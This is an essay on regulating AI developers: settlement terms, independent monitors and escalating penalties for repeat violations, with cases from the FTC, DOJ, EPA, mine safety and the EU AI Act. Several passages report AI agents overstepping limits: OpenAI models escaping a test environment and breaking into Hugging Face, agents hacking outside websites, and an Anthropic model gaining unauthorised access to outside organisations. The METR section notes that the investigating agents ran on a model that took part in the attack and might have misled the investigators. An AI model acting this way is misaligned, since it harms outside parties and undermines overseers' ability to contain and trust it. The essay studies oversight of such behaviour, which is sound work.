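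In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly people whose friends had used a personality quiz. Facebook's assessor had reviewed the privacy programme for 2015 to 2017 and found it effective. In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends while its settings suggested users could prevent this. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

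The first order made that penalty possible, but its central promise was almost as vague as Boeing's, and seven years passed before the second. The 2019 terms are more exact. Facebook must report to the FTC within 30 days if someone gains unauthorised access to the data of 500 or more users. It must review the privacy risks of each new product in writing before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

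The second settlement also had a serious weakness, because it released Facebook from any claim that it had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, including claims the FTC didn't yet know about. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had also failed to comply fully with the new terms, and proposed to ban it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Facebook's parent, Meta, fought the proposal in court. These are allegations, but they suggest that exact terms and a record fine don't guarantee good behaviour.

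### Terms for an AI settlement

A settlement for a first violation of an AI reporting law will usually be a consent order or something similar, because these laws are mostly civil. In the EU AI Act's version, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a plea agreement becomes possible when someone has committed a crime, as at Cruise. Whatever its form, the settlement should contain six terms.

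| Term | What it should do | The problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted facts | State what happened, when, and who knew | A later argument over whether there was a first violation |
| Named cause | Describe the technical fault and the decision behind it | The firm calling the next incident unrelated |
| Testable correction | Give a measure, a pass mark and a deadline | Years of debate over whether a programme is adequate |
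| Data access | Let the regulator see logs, test results and hours of use | Dependence on the firm's own account |
| Related incidents | Require reports of anything with a similar cause, including near misses | A warning that stays inside the firm |
| Consequence of a breach | Say what follows, who decides and how soon | A second negotiation from scratch |

Firms will resist the first term most, because an admission helps injured people sue. A developer facing hundreds of claims may prefer a trial to an admission. A regulator can offer a compromise in which the firm admits the facts but not legal liability. If the firm refuses even that, the regulator should publish its own findings with the order, so that officials can compare them with a later case.

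The order should limit the regulator's access to data. Logs from a medical chatbot, for example, contain private details about patients, so the regulator should normally work with samples that don't identify anyone. But it should be able to run its own tests on the model without giving notice. The order should also require the developer to keep its logs for the whole term.

All six terms should bind the parent company, its subsidiaries and any model derived from the faulty one. The release should cover only the violations described in the settlement and lapse if the firm hid something important. Twenty years is probably too long for detailed technical terms, because the model they describe will be gone within two or three. Five years would be more realistic, with a yearly review in which the regulator can update the tests after hearing the firm's objections.

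#### A correction in weak and strong form

Take Alder Health, the imaginary developer whose triage model underrated chest pain in younger women. A weak version of the correction would be:

> Alder Health shall maintain a reasonable testing programme designed to prevent unsafe or biased recommendations.

Alder could comply with this on paper alone. If a second patient were injured, lawyers and expert witnesses could argue for months about what was reasonable. The term also binds only Alder Health, so its sister company could sell the same model under another name. A strong version would be:

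> Before releasing any update to Triage, or to any model derived from it, Alder and its subsidiaries shall test the update on the records of 1,000 women under 55 who had a heart attack. The regulator shall choose the records, and Alder shall not use them in training. If the update ranks more than 30 of these women as non-urgent, Alder shall not release it. Alder shall send the regulator the results within five days. If Alder releases an update that has not passed, it shall withdraw the update within 24 hours and pay a fixed sum for each day of use.

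An official can now establish a breach from one number and a release date. The number of records in the test matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a good update misses 2 percent of these heart attacks and a bad one misses 4 percent. With 1,000 records and a limit of 30 misses, the good update fails about 1 percent of the time and the bad one passes about 6 percent of the time. With only 100 records and a limit of three, the bad update would pass 43 percent of the time. A developer that negotiated a small test could therefore accept a strict-looking pass mark and still have a fair chance of getting a bad update through.

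A model that ranked every patient as urgent would pass the strong version, so the order would need a second test on women whose chest pain turned out to be harmless, with a limit on how many of them the model may rank as urgent. The strong version also doesn't cover strokes, so the general promise is still worth adding, along with the duty to report related incidents.

Other faults need different tests. After an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, the order might give an outside team the same model and 200 hours to get it out of the repaired test environment. If the team got the model out, the repair would have failed. If it couldn't, that would be some evidence that the repair worked, though a more capable model might find a way out that the team missed.

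Banning the use of an AI system is sometimes a simpler settlement term. In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security, which makes this a rare case of an AI deployer with an earlier settlement. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them. Inspectors can check a ban like this fairly easily, and it suits a shop that can hire guards instead. But banning a triage model that is right about most patients could do more harm than the model's errors.

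### The FTC's inquiries in 2026

The FTC may soon have to write such terms for the largest AI developers. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites. The day before the FTC's confirmation, technology leaders had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

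By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subpoenas as part of an investigation that began in the summer. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands and that the FTC planned to contact more organisations. The document demands run to 50 pages per company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

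These are steps in gathering evidence, and the FTC had not announced a complaint or a settlement when it sent the demands. If it settles with a developer, the first order may well carry no fine, as with Facebook in 2012, and would mainly define what later counts as a breach. That definition would depend on the legal basis of the case. An order based on deceptive marketing might govern only what the developer tells its customers. If so, the developer could release a dangerous model and still comply by describing it accurately. To require safer testing, the FTC would probably have to show that releasing the model without it was an unfair practice.

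## Appointing an independent monitor

An agency that orders a developer to test its models more safely needs someone to check that the developer complies. Few agencies can spare staff to spend months inside a company, so some settlements put a monitor there instead. *The Corporate Monitor* (Khanna and Dickinson, 2007) traces the idea to the special masters who assisted English judges in the sixteenth century. It dates the modern version, an outside expert paid by the offending company, to a 1994 agreement between prosecutors and the brokerage Prudential Securities.

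### From selection to the final report

The company usually proposes its own monitor. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the rules for the US Justice Department's Criminal Division. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all and recommend one to an internal committee. Candidates must certify that they haven't worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial interest in it. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends.

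The monitor then writes a work plan, interviews staff, tests the company's controls, recommends changes and reports to the government on whether the company has made them. In the last report, the monitor usually gives an opinion on whether the compliance programme works. Most monitors stay for 18 to 36 months, according to Ford and Hess's 2009 study *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, which is based partly on interviews with monitors, regulators and consultants.

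Some monitors can only advise, while others can give orders. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) describes the 2005 agreement with the drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb, which let the monitor require any step he thought necessary for compliance. He reported to prosecutors every quarter, and senior managers could read a report only after prosecutors had reviewed it. He also uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

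The company pays for the monitor's whole team. The public rarely learns what the team finds, because most reports are kept secret and the rest are published with heavy redactions.

### What happened to violations

Gallo and colleagues studied 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that listed companies signed from 2001 to 2019. Prosecutors required a monitor in 59 of them (31 percent), most often in cases of foreign bribery. The researchers counted violations using Violation Tracker, a database that the non-profit Good Jobs First compiles from penalties imposed by 47 federal agencies. Like Shirley, they used a difference-in-differences design to compare companies with and without a monitor before, during and after the agreement.

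Companies had an estimated 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while a monitor was on site than they would have had without one. The researchers found no significant reduction after the monitor left, and they conclude that violations returned to their earlier levels.

The paper equates the reduction with 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. That is too high for a single monitorship, because it comes from applying the percentages to 46 violations, the average company's total over 20 years. At that rate, a company would have about six violations during the average 31-month monitorship, so the monitor would prevent 1 to 1.5 of them.

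Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2 percent of the average company's annual net income. Dividing that cost by the estimated number of violations a monitorship prevents gives roughly $20 million to $47 million per violation prevented. Spending that much could be well worthwhile to prevent a fault that would have killed people, but it would be too much for a minor breach of employment law, and more than a third of the violations in the data concerned employment.

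### Whether the monitors caused the drop

Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor when the penalty was large or the agreement forced changes to the board, and less likely when the company had reported itself or had more independent directors. Any of these differences might explain the drop in violations, so Gallo and colleagues repeated the comparison with companies that were more alike.

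| Comparison | Fewer violations while the monitor was on site |
|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% |
| Companies matched on size, penalty, board and self-reporting | 23–25% |
| Companies weighted so that the two groups had similar finances and agreements | 25–32% |
| Companies whose agreements had similar wording, apart from the monitor | 18–19% |

The last comparison is the most persuasive in principle, because it estimates what a monitor adds when two companies have promised much the same reforms, but it is also the least certain statistically. The researchers also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect.

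The timing is some further evidence that monitors caused the improvement, since a permanent feature of a company wouldn't explain a change that lasted only as long as the monitor's stay. But that stay usually coincides with the period in which prosecutors can revive the charges. Managers at the companies with the worst offences may have been more afraid of that, and would then have behaved better even without a monitor.

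Another possibility is that other regulators scrutinized companies less because they knew a monitor was there. Gallo and colleagues found no significant fall in EPA inspections. But among companies that the EPA had inspected at least once, inspections fell by an estimated 23 percent or so, which could be chance but is about as large as the drop in violations. Environmental cases were also only a quarter of the violations. The researchers found that similar shares of both groups faced parallel lawsuits or regulatory action, but those cases concerned the original misconduct, so they are weak evidence about later scrutiny.

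### Whether the improvement really disappeared

The evidence that violations went back up is weaker than the evidence that they fell. In the main comparison, there were an estimated 9 percent fewer violations in the years after the monitor left. The margin of error runs from about 26 percent fewer to 12 percent more, so the data can't rule out a lasting improvement as large as the initial one. It is safer to conclude only that nobody has shown a lasting benefit.

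Gallo and colleagues also tried to measure whether managers' attitudes changed. They used software to count words related to ethics and compliance in the question-and-answer part of calls with investors, where managers are less scripted. The measure rose by 24 to 28 percent while the monitor was there. The paper reports that this gain also faded, but the estimates for the later period are slightly higher than those for the monitor's stay, though too uncertain to be statistically significant.

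Among the companies with monitors, this measure improved more, and the gains lasted longer, when the monitor had done the job before or served a longer term. The researchers found no such link with violations, perhaps because they had too few cases to detect one. Since how managers talk to investors is also weak evidence of how their staff behave, the result is a modest reason to prefer experienced monitors and longer terms.

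Two other terms did better than monitors in the years after an agreement ended. Companies that had to change their accounting or internal controls had about 26 percent fewer violations than other companies in the study, and those that had to change their boards had about 15 percent fewer. Prosecutors didn't assign these terms at random either. But it makes sense that a new control would remain after a monitor leaves, which suggests monitors should spend much of their time building checks that will stay in place.

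### The fall in patenting

After monitoring ended, the monitored companies applied for fewer patents than the comparison companies. The paper reports a difference of 43 patents, although the estimate in its table fits 43 percent better. The stock market's valuation of the monitored companies' patents fell by 56 percent relative to the comparison group. Their research spending had already fallen while the monitor was on site.

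These results are statistically weaker than the main finding on violations, and the researchers can only suggest why they occurred. Managers may have avoided risky projects while an outsider was watching, and research takes time to produce patents. At an AI developer, a similar fall could mean fewer useful products or fewer reckless ones, so a regulator would want to know which projects the firm had dropped. The possibility of losing useful products is a good reason to limit a monitor to the systems and decisions behind the violation.

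### Lawyers, secrecy and Volkswagen's culture

Of the 57 monitors Gallo and colleagues could identify, 86 percent had a law degree and 72 percent had been prosecutors. Only a quarter had been monitors before. Legal training helps with interviewing witnesses and writing a report that will stand up in court, but it doesn't teach anyone how to find a fault in an engine or an AI model.

Ford and Hess concluded that monitorships were much less ambitious in practice than government announcements implied, and might not achieve their goals consistently. They saw a precedent in the trustees whom courts had appointed to rid American trade unions of organised crime. Those trustees, nearly always former prosecutors, published no reports and rarely spoke to each other, so each had to work out a strategy from scratch. Secrecy about corporate monitors likewise makes it hard for them to learn from each other,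 and it prevents outsiders from checking whether a monitor was too lenient.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 after fitting diesel cars with software to cheat on emissions tests. Its monitor, former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, had one of the broadest assignments. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* that his task covered both technical compliance and the culture behind years of deception, including how leaders answered for their decisions and how staff could report problems internally.

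Root Martinez gives no figures on Volkswagen's conduct afterwards, so we can't tell from this case whether a monitor can change a company's culture. She argues that a monitor who tries to needs a team with expertise in law, organisations and the industry. That is plausible, particularly for a fraud that engineers had to carry out. But culture is hard to write into a settlement. A regulator can much more easily check whether a safety engineer has the power to delay a release, and whether anyone has overruled that engineer, than whether the company has become honest.

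### American policy since 2025

The US Justice Department's willingness to use monitors changes with its leadership. Under the March 2023 policy of its Criminal Division, prosecutors applied no presumption for or against a monitor and considered ten factors, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* explains. Galeotti, who then headed the division, replaced that policy in May 2025. Prosecutors must now weigh four considerations:

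- whether the crime might recur in a way that significantly affects US interests, taking account of any earlier offences;
- whether another regulator can supervise the company well enough;
- how good the compliance programme and culture are when the case settles;
- whether the company can test and update its own controls.

Prosecutors may not impose a monitor as punishment, and the expected benefit must outweigh the cost and disruption. The division caps the monitor's hourly rate and must approve a cost estimate before each phase of work. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year. *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), by lawyers at Morgan Lewis, lists the cost limits and these meetings among the most notable changes.

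The department also reviewed existing monitorships, ending some early and keeping others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025). If the benefit of a monitor fades after the monitor leaves, ending a monitorship early saves money but gives up some of the only improvement researchers have measured.

These rules don't cover every American case. The department's Antitrust Division issued its own policy in January 2025, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025), and a civil agency such as the FTC would make its own choice. But if prosecutors settled with an AI developer, the second consideration could favour a monitor, because no federal regulator routinely supervises how developers test their models.

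### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The closest thing to an AI monitor so far was a voluntary and much shorter inquiry. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI largely controlled the scope of the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar activity during training since May. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.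 A regulator trying to prevent a repeat would most want to know these three things.

OpenAI gave the researchers generous access in some ways. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

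But Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. Wijk and colleagues had so much data that they had to use AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

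OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although it had agreed to let the researchers describe the general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because the researchers could have used the statement to signal a serious disagreement.

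METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers also disclosed that they wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A monitor with legal powers would feel less of this pressure.

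The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since gone further. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### A monitor for an AI developer

Many settlements won't need an independent monitor. In the Alder Health example, an official could run the agreed test on patient records without being based at the company. A monitor is worth the cost when the regulator can't check the correction from outside, or when the firm has hidden something before. An AI system's escape from a test environment would often justify a monitor, because the evidence is in internal systems and the fix may depend on how staff set up each test.

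#### The team

The monitoring team's leader should be able to judge a technical argument, and at least two members should be able to run AI models and find ways to make them fail. The team also needs a security specialist, a lawyer, and someone who knows the industry where the harm occurred, such as an emergency doctor for a triage model. Very few AI engineers have been monitors, so one sensible arrangement is to pair a technical leader with a deputy who has done the job before.

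At American rates, such a team could ruin a small company. The regulator could instead appoint one expert for a few days a month and limit the work to a single system. It could also pay part of the bill, since the public benefits from the monitoring.

#### Access

The settlement should give the monitor these powers, and make refusing any of them a breach:

- To run any model connected with the violation, including unreleased ones and versions the firm has withdrawn. The firm must keep a working copy of each until the monitorship ends.
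- To search logs, test results and incident records directly, so that the firm doesn't decide which ones are relevant.
- To examine training data and methods when they might explain the fault.
- To interview staff without a manager present, and to read the messages in which people decided to release a model.
- To analyse the evidence with tools that the developer didn't build.

Direct access also creates risks. A stolen copy of an advanced model could do more damage than the original violation, so the monitor should work on the developer's computers and never remove a copy of the model. The developer should record what the monitor's team opens, and the regulator should hold those records so that the developer's managers can't use them to track the investigation.

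The team shouldn't look for every possible offence, because that would raise the cost and make staff defensive. But if it comes across a serious danger outside its assignment, it should tell the regulator the same day.

#### Independence

Few people outside the large developers can test their most advanced models, and many of the people qualified to do so have worked for one of these companies, own shares in one or sell services to one. A ban on anyone who had ever dealt with the developer might leave nobody suitable. The two-year limits in the Justice Department's policy are a reasonable minimum, but they should also cover the monitor's employer and every member of the monitor's team. Candidates should also declare any free computing credits and any access to models that they need for their other work.

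The regulator should propose three candidates and let the developer object only to a conflict of interest or a lack of skill. This would reverse the American process, in which the company proposes the candidates. The judge in Boeing's case objected to similar company influence when he rejected a plea deal that gave Boeing a veto in the choice of monitor. The developer should pay for the monitor through the regulator, so that it can't threaten to withhold the monitor's next payment.

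#### What the public sees

The monitor should send each full report to the regulator and the firm at the same time. Every six months the regulator should publish a summary of a few pages, covering the tests the team ran, the results, the recommendations the firm hasn't yet carried out, and any access it refused. The regulator would have the final say on deletions, the opposite of the arrangement at OpenAI.

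Some staff will speak less freely if they expect their words to be published, so the summary shouldn't identify them. The regulator should also share the monitor's methods and test code with later monitors, so they don't start from nothing as the union trustees did.

#### Checks that taper off

Monitorships usually end on a date known in advance, so a firm can wait them out. Reducing checks gradually would make waiting less useful. No study has compared a gradual ending with a sudden one, but a gradual ending is an inexpensive precaution given how uncertain the lasting benefit of monitoring is.

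Suppose a developer releases 20 updates a year and skips a required safety test on two of them. The monitor examines ten randomly chosen updates and always notices a missing test. The chance of missing both skipped tests is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 percent, so the chance of catching at least one is about 76 percent.

| Year | Who checks | Updates examined | Chance of catching at least one of the two |
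|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor, full time | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | Monitor, full time | 10 | 76% |
| 3 | Monitor, part time | 5 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | Regulator, without notice | 2 | 19% in each year |

The developer shouldn't learn which updates the monitor has randomly chosen to check until after they are released, or it could test those properly and skip the others. For a dangerous system, the monitor would also check the most important updates before release.

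If the monitor or regulator finds a skipped test, the checks should return to the first year's level. The regulator shouldn't reduce them merely because a year has passed. Before each reduction, the developer's own staff should run the tests for three months while the monitor repeats a sample. The regulator should reduce the checks only if the two sets of results agree, because a mismatch means the developer isn't ready to check itself.

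## Raising penalties for repeat violations

If a developer skips safety tests again after settling a case, the first penalty wasn't enough to stop it. Economic theory supports making the next penalty larger only under certain conditions, and agencies that can raise penalties for repeat violations have often failed to do so.

### When theory favours a heavier second penalty

If the first fine already equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, raising it for a second violation would make it too large, and might lead a firm to abandon a useful product because of one mistake years earlier. The argument for escalation therefore depends on first penalties being too small, as they often are.

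Polinsky and Shavell (1998) pointed out in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that the prospect of a heavier second penalty can deter the first offence too. Suppose a developer could gain from the same violation two years running, with a 20 percent chance of detection each year. The fine is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. If the regulator catches the developer in the first year, the developer pays $10 million and faces an extra $20 million if caught again. If it would break the law again anyway, that risk adds an average of $4 million to what it pays. The expected cost of the first violation therefore rises from $2 million to $2.8 million.

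A record also helps a regulator tell which offenders need more deterring. This works less well for firms than for people, because all the managers responsible may have left, and a very large firm will build up a record simply because of its size.

Raising penalties for repeat violations has two drawbacks. A firm with one violation has more reason to hide the next, so concealment needs its own heavy penalty. And if officials keep first penalties low to leave room for higher ones, they accept more first violations. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but not for a model whose first failure could kill people.

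### Watching past violators more closely

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation of why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one of them more often. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students, who made 61 decisions each for real money. One version had these rules:

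| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the watched group | A player who complied has a 90% chance of moving back |

Complying cost 200 per period, more than the expected fine of 150 in the watched group, so a player who thought only one period ahead would have violated. But complying also gave the player a chance to return to the trusted group, where the expected fine was 10. By the model's formula, a player in the watched group who complies until released, and does the same whenever sent back, expects to pay about 877 in total, compared with 1,500 for a player who never complies.

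This incentive depends on how likely a compliant player is to return after an inspection. If the chance were only 10 percent, the cost of complying would rise to about 1,737, and never complying would be cheaper.

The students followed the model only roughly. In the version above, they complied 63 percent of the time in the watched group and 11 percent in the trusted group, while the model predicted 100 percent and zero. Violations became more common when the chance of returning was lower, as the theory suggests. Students playing for about $13 may behave differently from corporations, but the low figure for the trusted group is a warning that Harrington's scheme gets more compliance out of a few inspectors partly by letting trusted firms cheat.

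According to Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of the same puzzle, in which an agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. If agencies get results this way, rigid penalty increases for repeat violations would leave them less to bargain with.

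### Escalation in air pollution enforcement

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from the EPA, which labels the worst air polluters "high priority violators" and then inspects and fines them more. An earlier draft of the main study, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes a Texas oil refinery that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. The next year, a small release similar to earlier ones brought double the usual fine. The refinery remained under extra scrutiny until it had made two investments in pollution control, and it lost the label in 2013.

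The researchers used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. In their model, each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, weighing the cost against the inspections and fines it expects if it doesn't. The researchers estimated from the plants' actual choices how much investment, inspections and fines cost them, then simulated what plants would do under other rules.

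Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimate in the published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) that if the EPA stopped escalating penalties for repeat violations but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. The EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent to keep the damage constant without escalation.

According to the draft, high priority violators paid average fines about 13 times higher than ordinary violators did, although their pollution did only about twice as much damage. For a typical plant, being on the list was itself equivalent to a fine of $10,900 per quarter, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation. Making fines rise even more steeply would have achieved little more.

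The draft also estimates how much additional pollution damage results from lenient penalties for first violations. If every plant had paid a fine equal to the damage it caused, pollution damage would have been 13 percent lower, but average fines would have been about 182 times higher. Blundell and colleagues conclude that escalating penalties suit a regulator that finds large fines hard to impose, but not one that can impose them freely.

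These figures come from simulations, since the EPA never abolished escalation. The researchers lacked detailed pollution data for most plants, and they assumed that plants had an accurate idea of how regulators would treat them. Escalation also suits air pollution unusually well, because plants can usually fix the problem by buying equipment and inspectors can check that they did. Testing, keeping logs and reporting on time are the AI developer duties most similar to this. The results are much weaker evidence about preventing a rare disaster.

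### What the systematic reviews found

There is much less evidence that punishment works for corporate crime as a whole. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections, sanctions and other official measures, but had enough data to calculate an average effect for only 19 of 40 possible categories. Most of the averages pointed towards less offending, but some pointed towards more, and few were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions tended to deter offending, again with few significant results. Studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects, so some of the apparent deterrence probably comes from poor methods.

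Two years later, many of the same researchers reported a more encouraging result. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not consistently. Studies of several measures used together found a consistent reduction among both companies and individuals.

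This is a reason to combine fines with inspections and help in complying, but not a strong one. The better result comes from the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, in which 3ie, an organisation that grades reviews of policy research, has low confidence. It has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues. A study of several measures at once also can't show which of them caused the result.

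Later research hasn't settled the matter. The air pollution model implies that escalation has a large effect, but the long-term studies of corporate offenders have mixed results on whether sanctions make much difference. Kluin and colleagues add that nobody knows how criminal, civil and regulatory actions affect reoffending when a firm faces all three.

### How escalation fails in practice

#### Mines

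In 1977 Congress gave the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) stricter enforcement powers over American mines with a "pattern of violations". Once MSHA had notified a mine that it had such a pattern, it would order miners out of the affected area for each new serious violation until the operator fixed it. The mine would stay under this rule until an inspection of the whole site found no serious violations.

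The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) didn't successfully use its power to declare a pattern of violations until 2011. Its rules counted only violations that had become final, so an operator could keep a violation from counting by appealing it. After Congress raised mine safety penalties in 2006, operators appealed much more often, and by early 2010 around 16,000 cases were pending. MSHA also warned a mine before declaring a pattern, which gave the mine time to improve just enough to avoid one.

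In 2007 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) warned the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia about its repeated violations. The mine reduced its serious violations and avoided stricter enforcement. In 2009 a computer program error left it off the next list of mines to warn, and a fatal explosion followed in April 2010. We can't tell whether the error led to deaths, because a second warning might only have brought another brief improvement. In 2013 MSHA stopped giving mines a warning first and began counting violations that were still under appeal.

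#### Workplaces

OSHA has had more trouble following up. In 2009 the Labor Department's inspector general examined its programme for employers with records of serious violations. In 97 percent of the sampled cases that qualified, OSHA had missed at least one required step, such as inspecting the employer's other sites.

OSHA replaced it in 2010 with the Severe Violator Enforcement Program. Employers with certain wilful, repeated or uncorrected violations face follow-up inspections, often at several of their workplaces, and OSHA publishes their names. OSHA lists employers while they are still contesting the case, and removes them if the violations that qualified them are not upheld. This avoids the delay that severely weakened the mine-safety power, but an employer that is later cleared may spend years on a public list of severe violators. Follow-up inspections are also difficult in construction,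 because the site may close before the inspector returns.

Since 2022, an employer has usually been able to leave the list three years after correcting the hazards, or after two if it agrees to adopt a safety management system. Previously, the waiting period began when the case became final. Starting it at the correction is better because it rewards employers for fixing hazards quickly.

#### Cartels

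The European Commission can increase a cartel fine by up to 100 percent for each earlier infringement. The total can't exceed 10 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, so this cap can reduce or cancel the increase. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover would normally pay €700 million. Doubling the fine for one earlier cartel gives €1.4 billion, but the company would pay only €1 billion, the same as it would with two earlier cartels.

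Poor records have also weakened the increases. In 2008 the Commission raised the French glassmaker Saint-Gobain's fine for a car-glass cartel by 60 percent because of earlier decisions. In 2014 an EU court halved that increase, partly because the Commission had addressed one of those decisions to a subsidiary rather than its parent. The fine fell from €880 million to €715 million. An AI regulator that intends to count a case against a whole corporate group should therefore name the parent in the first order and give it a chance to respond.

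### The limits in AI laws

Most of the main AI laws have no fixed increase for a repeat violation. New York's is the clear exception.

| Law | Largest fine | Increase for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | None fixed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models and most high-risk duties | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | None fixed |
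| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Reportedly $3 million per violation | Unclear |

European officials can still weigh a firm's record, because the Act requires them to consider the gravity of a violation and, for high-risk systems, any aggravating factor. In California the fine depends on severity, so a court might treat a repeat violation as more severe and impose a larger fine, but the maximum would still be $1 million.

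The Illinois figure comes from Tech Jack Solutions, which wrote before the governor signed the law and told readers to check the number against the bill. The figure may apply only to repeat violations, because $3 million is New York's limit for later violations and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

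Illinois may deter more through detection than through its fines. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither of the other states requires. If the audits are thorough, a developer will find it harder to repeat a violation unnoticed.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

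Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and seek fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, which was probably when the Commission announced the requests. More than 30 companies received them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others concerned copyright and transparency.

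In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office considered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

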